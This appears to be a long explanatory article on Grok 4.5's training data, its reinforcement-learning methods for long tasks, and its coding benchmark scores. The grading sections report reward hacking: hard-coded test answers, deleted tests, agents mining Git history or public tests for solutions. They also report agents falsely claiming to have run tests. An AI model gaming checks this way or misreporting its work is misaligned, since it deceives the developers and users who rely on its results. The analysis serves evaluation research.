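Whether Grok 4.5 counts as one of Cursor's "models" is also debatable. Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI and placed it in its "first-party model pool", so Cursor could argue that its terms covered the training. But SpaceXAI was a separate company during the training and sells the model through its own console. Cursor's undated entry in Slack's app directory is narrower than its terms, allowing Cursor to store limited usage and code data when Privacy Mode is off, "but never for third-party training". A user who relied on that promise would have some reason to object.

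The companies did not say in their launch posts or the model card whether SpaceXAI itself received the session records, or what they removed to make the data anonymous. Deleting names and email addresses would protect individual developers, but not a pricing formula that a company had written into its software.

Cursor edited its data-use page around the time of the April SpaceX agreement. ConductAtlas recorded versions of the page from 9 June and 15 July. In the June version, Cursor warned that it might share prompts and limited telemetry (technical data about usage) with the provider of any model a user selected, but it exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025. In the July version, Cursor removed both the warning and the exemption, and added SpaceXAI to the list of providers whose own retention policies users should consult.

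The July edit removed a written protection for long-standing users, but it also removed the warning, so the new text does not show whether Cursor now shares more data or less. ConductAtlas rated the edit as neutral for users. The mention of SpaceXAI looks routine, since ConductAtlas recorded Cursor adding Meta to the same list in September. The edit came a week after the model's release, too late to authorise the use of the sessions the model had been trained on.

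The Cursor data probably also includes text from rival models. The Slack entry lists OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models among those available in Cursor, and a session record normally contains the agent's replies. The EU form's section on synthetic data covers only material that a provider generates or has someone generate for it. xAI could therefore accurately name only its own models there, even if the Cursor records contained a lot of a competitor's output.

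OpenAI has since decided to end its agreement with Cursor. It wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. OpenAI based its decision on contracts between companies, not on the consent of Cursor's users.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

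California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data before they offer a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to people in the state. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics the law covers. Developers must identify the sources or owners of their datasets, give the number of data points at least as a range, state whether they bought or licensed the data, give the collection dates, and disclose any use of synthetic data. Full answers would fill several gaps in what is known about Grok 4.5's training data, but the law does not expressly require developers to give each field's share of the data or list individual works.

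xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Popular AI summarises the arguments on both sides. xAI contends that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that forced disclosure of trade secrets amounts to an unconstitutional taking of property. Even a partial account of its sources, it argues, could show rivals which data to collect. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which helps people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. It adds that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

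On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's training data disclosure law against xAI while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its property claim too abstract, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reported. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing", but to win the order xAI had to show that it was likely to prevail.

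xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, sided with the state there. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that large developers act as gatekeepers of information about their own systems. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to grant xAI temporary relief, and the duty to publish remains in force.

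The trade-secret argument against publishing a summary is weak if the summary can be as general as the one xAI filed in the EU, in which xAI answered many of the same questions without naming a dataset. The argument would be stronger if California could demand much more detail.

Popular AI reports that xAI's California disclosure also lists only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. But the document Popular AI links to is dated 31 December 2025, half a year before Grok 4.5, and its file name is that of xAI's frontier AI framework, a different document. The report is therefore weak evidence of what xAI filed in California, and it doesn't show that xAI filed anything for Grok 4.5.

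### What rival developers disclosed

The legal research group LawAI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted AB 2013 disclosures without suing. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin described OpenAI's disclosure as a short summary that touches on all 12 topics, and Anthropic's as more structured. OpenAI's summary is hardly more specific than xAI's EU form. According to Popular AI, the summary groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into a few broad sources, including public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

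Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares xAI's EU form with those for ten other models. OpenAI, for GPT-5.5, and Meta, for Muse Spark, ticked the same top size bands as xAI and reported the same six main kinds of source. Google answered only three of the six source questions for Gemini 3 Pro. The size bands are so wide that SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, falls into the same text band as Grok 4.5. All of the answers come from the developers themselves, and no one has audited them.

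xAI's silence about amounts and named sources is therefore usual compared with OpenAI and Meta. The lawsuit and the late model card are less usual, and xAI was the first developer in Maynard's collection to file the form without signing the Code of Practice. Before Grok 4.5, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* had also scored the company zero on disclosing which of its products supplied the most user data for training.

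Some smaller developers have given more precise figures. Bria, which trains its image model only on commercially licensed pictures, entered "479 million images" on its form. Moonshot gave a figure of about 15 trillion text and visual tokens in its technical report on Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor built Composer 2.5, although Maynard found no EU summary for Kimi K2.5.

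## How was the model trained to carry out long tasks?

The companies disclosed more about how they trained Grok 4.5 to do long tasks than about its training data, but their launch posts describe the method in only a few paragraphs. The closest documentation of Grok 4.5's training is Cursor's March report on its coding model Composer 2, though the two teams may have changed any part of that method in the four months between the models.

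### Why long tasks are hard

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail at most long jobs. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single failed step ruins the job, the agent completes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes about 61% of 50-step jobs and 37% of 100-step jobs.

| Steps in the job | 98% success per step | 99% | 99.9% |
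|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 61% |

Jobs of this length are common. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7, a later model, took 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1, the company's own test of coding agents, and scored 48.6%. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the formula would give 33% for 110 steps. A score of 48.6% would require each step to succeed about 99.3% of the time.

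The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't undo them, but neither assumption is quite true. Errors tend to cluster in difficult jobs, which raises the share of jobs completed for the same average error rate. If an agent makes no errors in half of its jobs and succeeds at 98% of steps in the other half, it still succeeds at 99% of steps on average, but it completes 57% of 100-step jobs instead of the 37% the formula gives.

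The second assumption matters more for training. An agent that breaks something can often see the damage, for example in a failed test, and repair it. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of completing the job becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps and repairs half of its errors completes 61% of 100-step jobs, the same share it would complete without repairs if the jobs were half as long. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes 90%. Repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong, but at ten steps per repair, this lowers the 90% by only about one percentage point.

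An agent can therefore improve at long tasks by making fewer errors per step, taking fewer steps, or repairing more of its errors. The companies claimed progress on all three. SpaceXAI said that Grok 4.5 solves tasks in under half the steps that comparable models take, and Cursor said that the practice environments train the model to recover from mistakes and check its results.

### What the reinforcement learning covered

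Pretraining alone does little to teach a model to carry out long tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) wrote of its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, that the early stages of training give a model broad knowledge but don't specify how it should solve long tasks or how much computation to spend on an answer. Microsoft taught those things with reinforcement learning, as SpaceXAI and Cursor did for Grok 4.5.

When V9, the base model of Grok 4.5, finished training in late May, Musk wrote that fine-tuning was under way and that reinforcement learning would begin in a few days. If reinforcement learning began on time, the team had about five weeks for it before the launch.

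SpaceXAI said it trained the model on hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering and "other technical work", with automated and model-based grading. According to the model card, training used "human and synthetic reward signals", so people's judgments also played some part, but SpaceXAI did not say on which tasks.

Developers may need so many tasks partly because they often use each one only once. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same request twice, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. A model that sees a task repeatedly can memorise the answer and earn the reward without becoming more skilled.

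### How Cursor built the practice tasks

For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified a problem and how to check a solution. Large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the training environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The engineers' part was the most important, because a faulty check rewards the wrong behaviour even if the agents build everything else well.

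Cursor didn't publish an example, but Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour there, described one method in a conference talk before the launch. According to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), the team generates a complex working application, deletes a feature or some of its files, and keeps the tests that fail as a result. The model has to rebuild the missing feature, using any approach, and earns the reward when all the tests pass.

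The sales dashboard from the earlier sections could become such a task. An agent would build the dashboard with its charts, database and tests, then delete all the code that calculates medians. The model would receive the damaged project and a request to make the median chart work again. One of the remaining tests would check that the code returns 2.5 as the median of (1, 2, 3, 4). Nobody has to write a sample solution, because the deleted code already shows that a solution exists.

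The agents' testing matters because an environment can have flaws that are hard to see. If a test still passes after the deletion, the model can earn credit for doing nothing. If a test depends on a detail the request never mentions, such as the name of a function, even a good solution will fail.

Automation lets a developer produce synthetic tasks in bulk. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

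Cursor also tried to make training resemble real use. For Composer 2, it ran each attempt on a separate virtual machine with a full set of programming tools, and gave the model the same harness that customers use. It ran a copy of the editor's server software so that features such as code search would work as they do in the product. It made training stricter in a few places, for instance by rejecting imprecise tool calls that the product would have accepted.

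### Why the tasks have to defeat leading models

Cursor said it had to make many of the problems so difficult that even frontier models fail at them. The reason is that a model learns from a task only when its attempts get different scores. With eight attempts and a probability *p* of passing, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

When the model passes half the time, 99% of groups of attempts contain both passes and failures. The share falls to 57% at a 90% pass rate and to 8% at a 99% pass rate. A company that kept its old tasks while the model improved would soon use most of its computation on attempts that do not change the model.

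The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 1% of the time is as wasteful as one it solves 99% of the time. Cursor can't have meant that the model in training always failed completely. Either the model solved these problems occasionally, or the graders gave partial credit, so one failed attempt could still score better than another.

The right difficulty also changes during training. In the later stages of Composer 2's training, Cursor gave the model more of the harder tasks. It judged difficulty by simple signs, such as how many turns an attempt took and how much the model wrote while reasoning. These signs are easy to measure but imperfect, since an attempt can also run long because the request is unclear.

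### Grading by tests

A test can check a program in seconds and gives the same result every time. Because it checks only the final state of the software, it can be used to reward a long attempt regardless of the steps the model took. But a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that passes, even if the software fails in other cases.

A model could pass the three checks for the median function with code that recognises the three lists and returns 2, 9 and 2.5 without calculating a median. If the model has permission to edit the tests, it could delete the one that fails. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. Hidden tests with other lists would catch the memorised answers, and locking the test files would prevent the model from deleting tests.

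Robinson said Cursor saw subtler versions of this while training a new model. Agents searched a project's Git history, the record of all its past changes, for the solution or useful pieces of it, and searched the internet for copies of public tests that contained the answers. The deleted-feature method is especially vulnerable to the Git search because the missing code may still be in the history.

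For its evaluations, Cursor removes the history before a run and allows access only to approved websites. Training under the same restrictions would leave a model less prepared for the job, because programmers normally use both the history and the internet.

### Grading against a list of criteria

Few of these checks work for a legal memo. Suppose a company asks whether it may sell a subsidiary without its lender's consent. An experienced lawyer might write 20 criteria for a good answer, such as finding the consent clause, spotting an exception for small sales, and concluding that the exception does not apply. A second language model, the judge, then checks the memo against each criterion.

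The developer must then turn 20 verdicts into a reward. One option is to use the criterion pass rate, the share of criteria the memo meets. A memo that gets everything right except the conclusion would score 95%, although the error could seriously harm the client. The alternative is to reward only a memo that meets every criterion. Some tests of finished models, including Harvey's legal benchmark, use this standard to calculate their all-pass rate.

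An all-pass reward, however, gives a weak model little to learn from. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 80% of the time, and the criteria are independent, only about 1% of its memos meet all 20. In more than 90% of groups of eight memos, every memo would fail and the model would learn nothing. If it meets each criterion 95% of the time, 36% of its memos pass. Partial credit is therefore more useful early in training, and an all-pass reward becomes practical once the model is good.

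| | Code graded by tests | Memo graded against criteria |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader examines | How the program behaves when it runs | What the text contains |
| Consistency | Usually the same verdict every time | The judge may decide differently on a second reading |
| What it can miss | Cases without a test, untidy code | Errors outside the list, invented sources |
| What a model can exploit | Special cases for known inputs, edited tests, answers found in the history | Long lists of possible issues, confident wording, claims that the judge can't check |

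A model trained on the memo task might learn to mention every issue that could appear on a list, leaving the client to work out which ones matter. It might also learn to cite a convincing but nonexistent case if the judge can't look it up. A judge from the same model family may share the trained model's gaps in knowledge and miss its errors. Robinson's slides showed smaller models derived from Composer 2.5 working as judges and reward models, so Cursor faces this risk.

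A financial model falls between the two. Software can recalculate a spreadsheet, confirm that the balance sheet balances, and check that profit changes when the growth rate does. An agent could still pass the balance check by inserting a number to make up the difference, and it could type in results instead of writing formulas. Changing several inputs would expose the typed-in results. But calculation can't settle whether 12% growth is a sensible assumption for a declining retailer, so that question needs a criterion and a judge.

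Graders can also combine methods. The Grok 4.6 model card describes FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that uses tests to check a program's behaviour and project maintainers' criteria to assess its style and scope. Certain faults prevent a pass. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, graders use a list of criteria and compare two models' work side by side. SpaceXAI described these as tests of the finished model, and it has not said how it combined tests and judges in training.

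Both types of grading can encourage false reports if the grader relies on the agent's account of its work. An agent might write that it ran the tests when it didn't. SpaceXAI checks for this with an internal benchmark, FalseClaimBench, which compares what an agent reports with the final state of its files. On this benchmark, 84% of Grok 4.5's reports were fully true, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 38% for the Chinese model GLM 5.2. About one in six of Grok 4.5's reports still contained something untrue, which matters to a user who has left an agent alone for hours.

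### Which step deserves the credit?

Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but in reinforcement learning a whole attempt may get a single score. Robinson noted that a long attempt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the dashboard repair fails at step 90 because the agent misread a file at step 12, the training software lowers the probability of all 90 steps, including the good ones. Good steps also appear in successful attempts, so these errors average out, but only over many attempts.

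For Composer 2.5, Cursor tried to make the training signal more precise by adding written feedback at particular points. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software inserts a reminder listing the available tools and has the model recalculate its probabilities for that step. The reminder makes the right call more probable, and the software then trains the model towards those probabilities without the reminder. The correction applies only to the bad step. Cursor probably had this method available for Grok 4.5, but neither launch post mentions it.

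The way software compares scores can distort what a model learns. One common method takes each attempt's difference from the group's average score and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores vary. If seven of eight attempts score 1 and the last one fails with 0, the failed attempt's adjusted difference is −2.65. If all eight succeed but one loses a hundredth of a point for being slightly long, that attempt's adjusted difference is also −2.65, so the method penalizes a trivial flaw as heavily as a complete failure. For this reason, Cursor left out the division when it trained Composer 2.

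Long jobs can also outgrow the context window. When this happens, Composer 2 stops to summarise its work, then continues from the summary. During training, Cursor applied the final score to the summaries as well as to the other steps. For example, if a summary left out the name of a faulty file and the model then failed, training made that kind of summary less likely. Cursor found that this method produced fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt and used far fewer tokens. On hard tasks, the model often summarised several times.

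Reinforcement learning seems to have taught Composer 2 to solve some tasks it could not solve before, at least in coding, where Cursor measured it. During training, the model's average score rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning creates, and some argue that it mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If that were the main effect here, the chance of at least one success would barely have changed.

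### Learning while attempts are still running

The simplest way to organise training is to wait until all attempts finish, update the model and start again. This wastes machine time when some attempts take much longer than others. Suppose eight machines each run one attempt. Seven finish in half an hour and the last takes eight hours. The machines work for only 11.5 of the 64 available machine-hours and are idle for the other 82%.

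SpaceXAI described its training system as "highly asynchronous". Some machines continuously run attempts at tasks while others update the model using the finished ones, so an agent can work on one task for many hours without delaying the rest of the training. The company said learning continued this way across tens of thousands of graphics processors.

This arrangement makes some of the training material stale. If the software updates the model every five minutes, the model changes 96 times during an eight-hour attempt. By the end, it may no longer make the mistakes it made in the first hour, and correcting those mistakes can then push it in an unhelpful direction. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, so a company that wants to train its model on long tasks has to deal with it.

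Cursor's main way of handling this for Composer 2 was to keep the versions close together. After every training step, it sent the machines running the attempts only the differences from the previous version, which came to a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion parameters. The machines could switch to the new version in the middle of an attempt, so the last hour of a job might come from a much newer version of the model than the first hour.

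Rounding differences can cause a further problem in mixture-of-experts models such as Composer 2 and Grok 4.5. The software that runs the attempts and the software that updates the model round the same calculations slightly differently, so a router might send the token `sort` to experts 7 and 31 during the attempt but to experts 7 and 12 during the update. The update would then adjust an expert that had no part in the answer. Cursor recorded the experts used in each attempt and had the training software reuse them, except where a choice looked implausible.

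A hardware failure during a long attempt can also wipe out hours of work, so Cursor saved snapshots of the virtual machines' files and memory. Parts of the system broke down many times during Composer 2's training, but the training continued.

SpaceXAI has since used C and C++, two programming languages known for speed, to rewrite its systems for reinforcement learning and for running models. It did this for Grok 4.8, the planned successor to Grok 4.7. The rewrite seems to have taken longer than planned. In mid-September Musk expected the model to enter reinforcement learning within days, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). He did not announce that it had done so until 10 November, and gave the rewrite as one reason for the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

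### Results per token

SpaceXAI said its reinforcement learning focused strongly on "per-token intelligence". It didn't define the phrase, but it cited low token counts as evidence in its launch post, so the phrase presumably means getting more done with less text.

A developer can train for this by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. The difficulty is that a hard job needs more steps than an easy one. For Composer 2, Cursor used a penalty that rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

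*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, increasing *x* from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, as does increasing it from 99 to 120. Five wasted units on a quick question therefore add as much to the penalty as 21 on a long repair. Under this penalty, Composer 2 learned to save effort in useful ways, such as making several tool calls at once.

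A length penalty that is too heavy can teach the model to give up. Suppose success is worth 1 point and the model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem. A full attempt loses 0.25 points to the penalty, while giving up early loses 0.02. On average, the full attempt scores −0.05 and giving up scores −0.02, so training favours giving up.

This appears to have happened with Grok 4.7. According to 鞭牛士Bianews' *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026), Musk postponed its release on 12 September and said the length penalty in reinforcement learning might have been too heavy, making the model give up on difficult problems too soon. IT之家 reported that the model was also not checking its work rigorously. Checking uses tokens and earns no extra reward when the first answer is already right, so a strong length penalty discourages the error-catching that long tasks need most.

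Musk was talking about Grok 4.7, and nobody has reported the same fault in Grok 4.5's training. But SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.5 both for long tasks and for using few tokens, and training for one can harm the other. Halving the steps in a 100-step job raises the success rate from 37% to 61% only if the remaining steps are as reliable as before, so a model that saves steps by skipping its checks can lose that gain.

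### Training changes in Grok 4.6 and 4.7

Later models received more training of the same general type. For Grok 4.6, Cursor described a longer supplemental training run, followed by reinforcement learning on knowledge work, general coding and several specialised fields, including web development, computer-aided design and tuning kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. On longer attempts, the developers began to see the model test its work more often before moving on. This suggests the habit was weaker in Grok 4.5.

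Cursor said it and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 from a new base model, larger than Grok 4.6's, with a longer run of reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. SpaceXAI said the mix of tasks was also harder. Both companies said the model is better at checking its work and handling long contexts. They also trained it to work in the harness of Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's assistant, to improve its conversation and general knowledge work.

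Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% (37.6% on Cursor's page) on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which SpaceXAI labels as multi-hour terminal work, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Practice on longer tasks may have contributed to the gain, but the companies changed the base model, the length of the training run and the mix of tasks at the same time, and they published no experiment that separates the effects.

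## How good is it at software engineering and science?

At launch, SpaceXAI published Grok 4.5's scores on three coding tests, one of them in two versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on all of them. Each figure below is the share of tasks a model solved in a single attempt, with the Claude and GPT models at their highest reasoning settings. The Terminal-Bench score for GLM 5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026).

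| Test | Grok 4.5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 80.4% | 58.6% | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| DeepSWE 1.0, each maker's harness | 62.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 55.8% | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1, common harness | 53% | 70% | 67% | 59% | 44% |

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete on a computer using typed commands. The 89 tasks range from training small models to system administration. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from the AI testing firm Vals AI, describes one in which the agent must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The program must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of 0.62 on reviews the agent has never seen. The agent gets credit only if its result passes every automated test.

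Version 2.1 dates from May, when Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. One of those had instructions to write a query in one database language but tests written for another.

Each Terminal-Bench task is worth 1.1 points, so the one-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 is less than one task. The benchmark's official leaderboard, which has no entry for Grok 4.5, lists margins of error of about two points for the top models. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are therefore effectively tied on the launch figures.

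Vals AI got a different result when it ran the models in the same harness, Terminus 2. Fable 5 scored 80.5%, GPT-5.5 76.4%, Opus 4.8 71.9% and Grok 4.5 67.8%, the same as GLM 5.2. These scores were lower than those in SpaceXAI's table by about 4 points for Fable 5, 7 each for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and more than 15 for Grok 4.5. Vals AI's scores for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are within three points of the official leaderboard's Terminus 2 results, so there is no obvious fault in its set-up.

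Still, a low score in an unfamiliar harness doesn't necessarily mean low ability. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 cut its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the agents had mostly run out of time. Artificial Analysis measured 81.6% for Grok 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, close to SpaceXAI's own figure, but does not name the harness next to the score.

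### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether an agent can make a change that programmers once made to a real project. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) builds each task from two consecutive saved versions of a project. The agent receives the older version, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that new functions should have. Its code must pass the tests that came with the real change without breaking tests that passed before. The original programmers' solutions average 107 lines across four files.

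The researchers tried to keep the tasks out of training data. They drew the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences could create legal trouble for a company that trains on the code, and bought 276 more from start-ups that keep their code private. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. SpaceXAI did not report a score for Grok 4.5 on the private set, so its 64.7% on the public tasks may overstate how well the model would do on a company's own code.

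OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the public set are broken. The audit appeared on 8 July, the day Grok 4.5 came out, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). A review by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. Some tests check for details that the task description never mentions, and others check too little. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. It had some interest in doing so, since its GPT-5.5 has the lowest score in SpaceXAI's table. But a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

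No model could score much above 70% without passing some of the broken tasks. Fable 5 scored 80.4%, so it must have passed at least 75 or so of them. Lax tests may explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. In *DeepSWE*, a talk about a rival test, Shi (2026) said that two earlier Anthropic models tried to recover the solution from the history, Opus 4.6 in 25% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 18%, while GPT models never did. Shi gave no figures for Grok 4.5, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

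Grok 4.5's gap to Opus 4.8 is about 33 tasks, far fewer than the number in doubt, so the order of those two models is uncertain. The gap to Fable 5 is about 115 tasks. Broken tasks and copying could account for some of it, but they would have to favour Fable 5 very heavily to account for all of it.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE was made by Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models. It avoids several of these faults because programmers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, often for open-source projects they help maintain. The solutions were never added to the public projects, so an agent can't find them there. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the agents have no internet access and that the tasks cover 91 projects in five programming languages. The Decoder said the test uses real GitHub issues, a description that would fit SWE-Bench Pro better.

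According to Shi, the prompts average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, while the reference solutions average 668 lines. Shi's example is a request for a function that runs other pieces of code, some of which finish immediately and some of which take time. The grader calls the function with one of each kind and checks that it waits for the slow one, so an agent that handles only the fast kind fails. The grader does not check how the agent organised the code or named its internal functions. Shi reported that Claude models dropped part of a multi-part request in about two thirds of the attempts the team examined.

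DeepSWE has weaknesses too. Shi acknowledged that it contains too little bug-hunting and restructuring of old code. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran version 1.0's 113 reference solutions through the benchmark's own tests, and four failed. Kim could not tell whether the failures came from faulty tasks, unreliable tests or changes in outside software. These four tasks can change a model's score by at most 3.5 points, and every model faces the same four.

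In June, Datacurve released version 1.1, which kept the tasks but repaired some of them and changed the grading. According to the company's announcement, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the agent must now commit its changes, which means formally saving them to the project. The grader copies only the committed code into a clean environment and tests it there, so an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the test software. The change may also penalise an agent that writes good code but forgets to commit it.

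Grok 4.5's two DeepSWE scores come from different versions of the benchmark, run in different harnesses. According to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.0*, Artificial Analysis produced the 62.0% by running each model in its maker's harness. Datacurve produced the 53% on version 1.1, running every model in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. Datacurve also published scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the older version in mini-SWE-agent.

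| Model | 1.0, maker's harness | 1.0, common harness | 1.1, common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 66.1% | – | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 70% | 67% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 58% | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | – | 53% |

Grok 4.5 lost 9 points, or about ten tasks, from the common harness and the new version together, and went from 6 points ahead of Opus 4.8 to 6 points behind it. Opus 4.8 gained about 2 points from the harness and then 1 from the new version. GPT-5.5 gained nearly 6 points from the harness and then lost 3 with the new version. Fable 5 gained 4 points from the two changes together.

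The new version alone probably did not cause the whole drop. Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and reasoning setting on both versions in the common harness, and the changes ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 9.1. If the new version lowered Grok 4.5's score by 3.8 points, the change of harness would still have lowered it by about 5. That estimate assumes the new grading affects Grok 4.5 roughly as it affects other models, which might not be true if, for example, Grok 4.5 often failed to commit its work. Two more runs would settle the matter, one in the common harness on version 1.0 and one in Grok Build on version 1.1, but SpaceXAI's announcement includes neither.

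One explanation is that Grok 4.5 depends on tools and instructions that Grok Build supplies, but it did well without them on an older test, which counts against the simplest form of this idea. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports results on 500 real bug reports, again in mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. Grok 4.5 solved 86.6%, ahead of GPT-5.5 (82.6%) and close to Opus 4.8 (88.6%), but well behind Fable 5 (95.0%). On the 42 tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, it solved 74%, the same as Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 solved 50%.

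Grok 4.5 can therefore work well in a bare harness, at least on bugs of moderate size. But those bug reports have been public for years, and the fixes may have been in models' training data. The harness may matter more on DeepSWE, where tasks are much longer and an agent has more to keep track of.

A customer who plans to use Grok Build has good reason to look at the 62.0%, because customers don't typically buy a model to use in mini-SWE-agent. The 53% is more relevant to a developer who wants to put Grok 4.5 into another product.

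### The claim to exceed comparable models

SpaceXAI said in its announcement that Grok 4.5 "exceeds comparable leading models" at real engineering tasks. In the company's own table, Grok 4.5 wins three of twelve comparisons with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It beats Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE 1.0, and GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. It never beats Fable 5, and it loses to all three models on DeepSWE 1.1.

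The announcement's claim is true only under a narrow reading of "comparable". Grok 4.5 beats GLM 5.2, a cheaper class of rival, on every test where both have a score. But the claim is false if "comparable" includes the models SpaceXAI chose for its charts. Opus 4.8 is the closest match, with each model winning two tests, so Musk's phrase "Opus-class" is a fairer description than the announcement's.

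Other models have since scored higher than all of these. Meta reported 79.0% on DeepSWE 1.1 for Muse Wonder Full in October, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Vals AI's runs.

### The CursorBench score that Cursor left out

Cursor published no score for Grok 4.5 on CursorBench, its own test. A footnote to Cursor's launch post said that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally been included in the training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test, though Cursor said the exact effect was unclear. Cursor removed the data for future models and was already preparing a larger update of the test.

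If such a copy includes the finished solution to a task, the model may reproduce it from memory, which could turn a failure into a pass. Even without the solution, the model may already know where the relevant files are and which functions they contain. It could then skip the search that other models have to make, though this might only save a few steps. Cursor didn't say which kind of help was possible here, so nobody outside the company can correct the score.

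Leaving the score out was right, and doing so doesn't affect the tests that Cursor did not write. But Cursor could spot this accident because it owned both the code and the test, and neither launch post reports a search of the training data for other tests. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had been online since 2025, and some Cursor users presumably work on the same open-source projects. DeepSWE is the least likely of the three to have been in the training data, because Datacurve published it on 26 May, around the time Grok 4.5's base model finished training.

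### Cost and the number of tokens

Grok 4.5's strongest independent coding result was a score of 76 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, reported in *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). GPT-5.5 in Codex also scored 76, and Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 77. At the time, the index was an equally weighted average of DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 questions that require an agent to trace how a program works and explain it.

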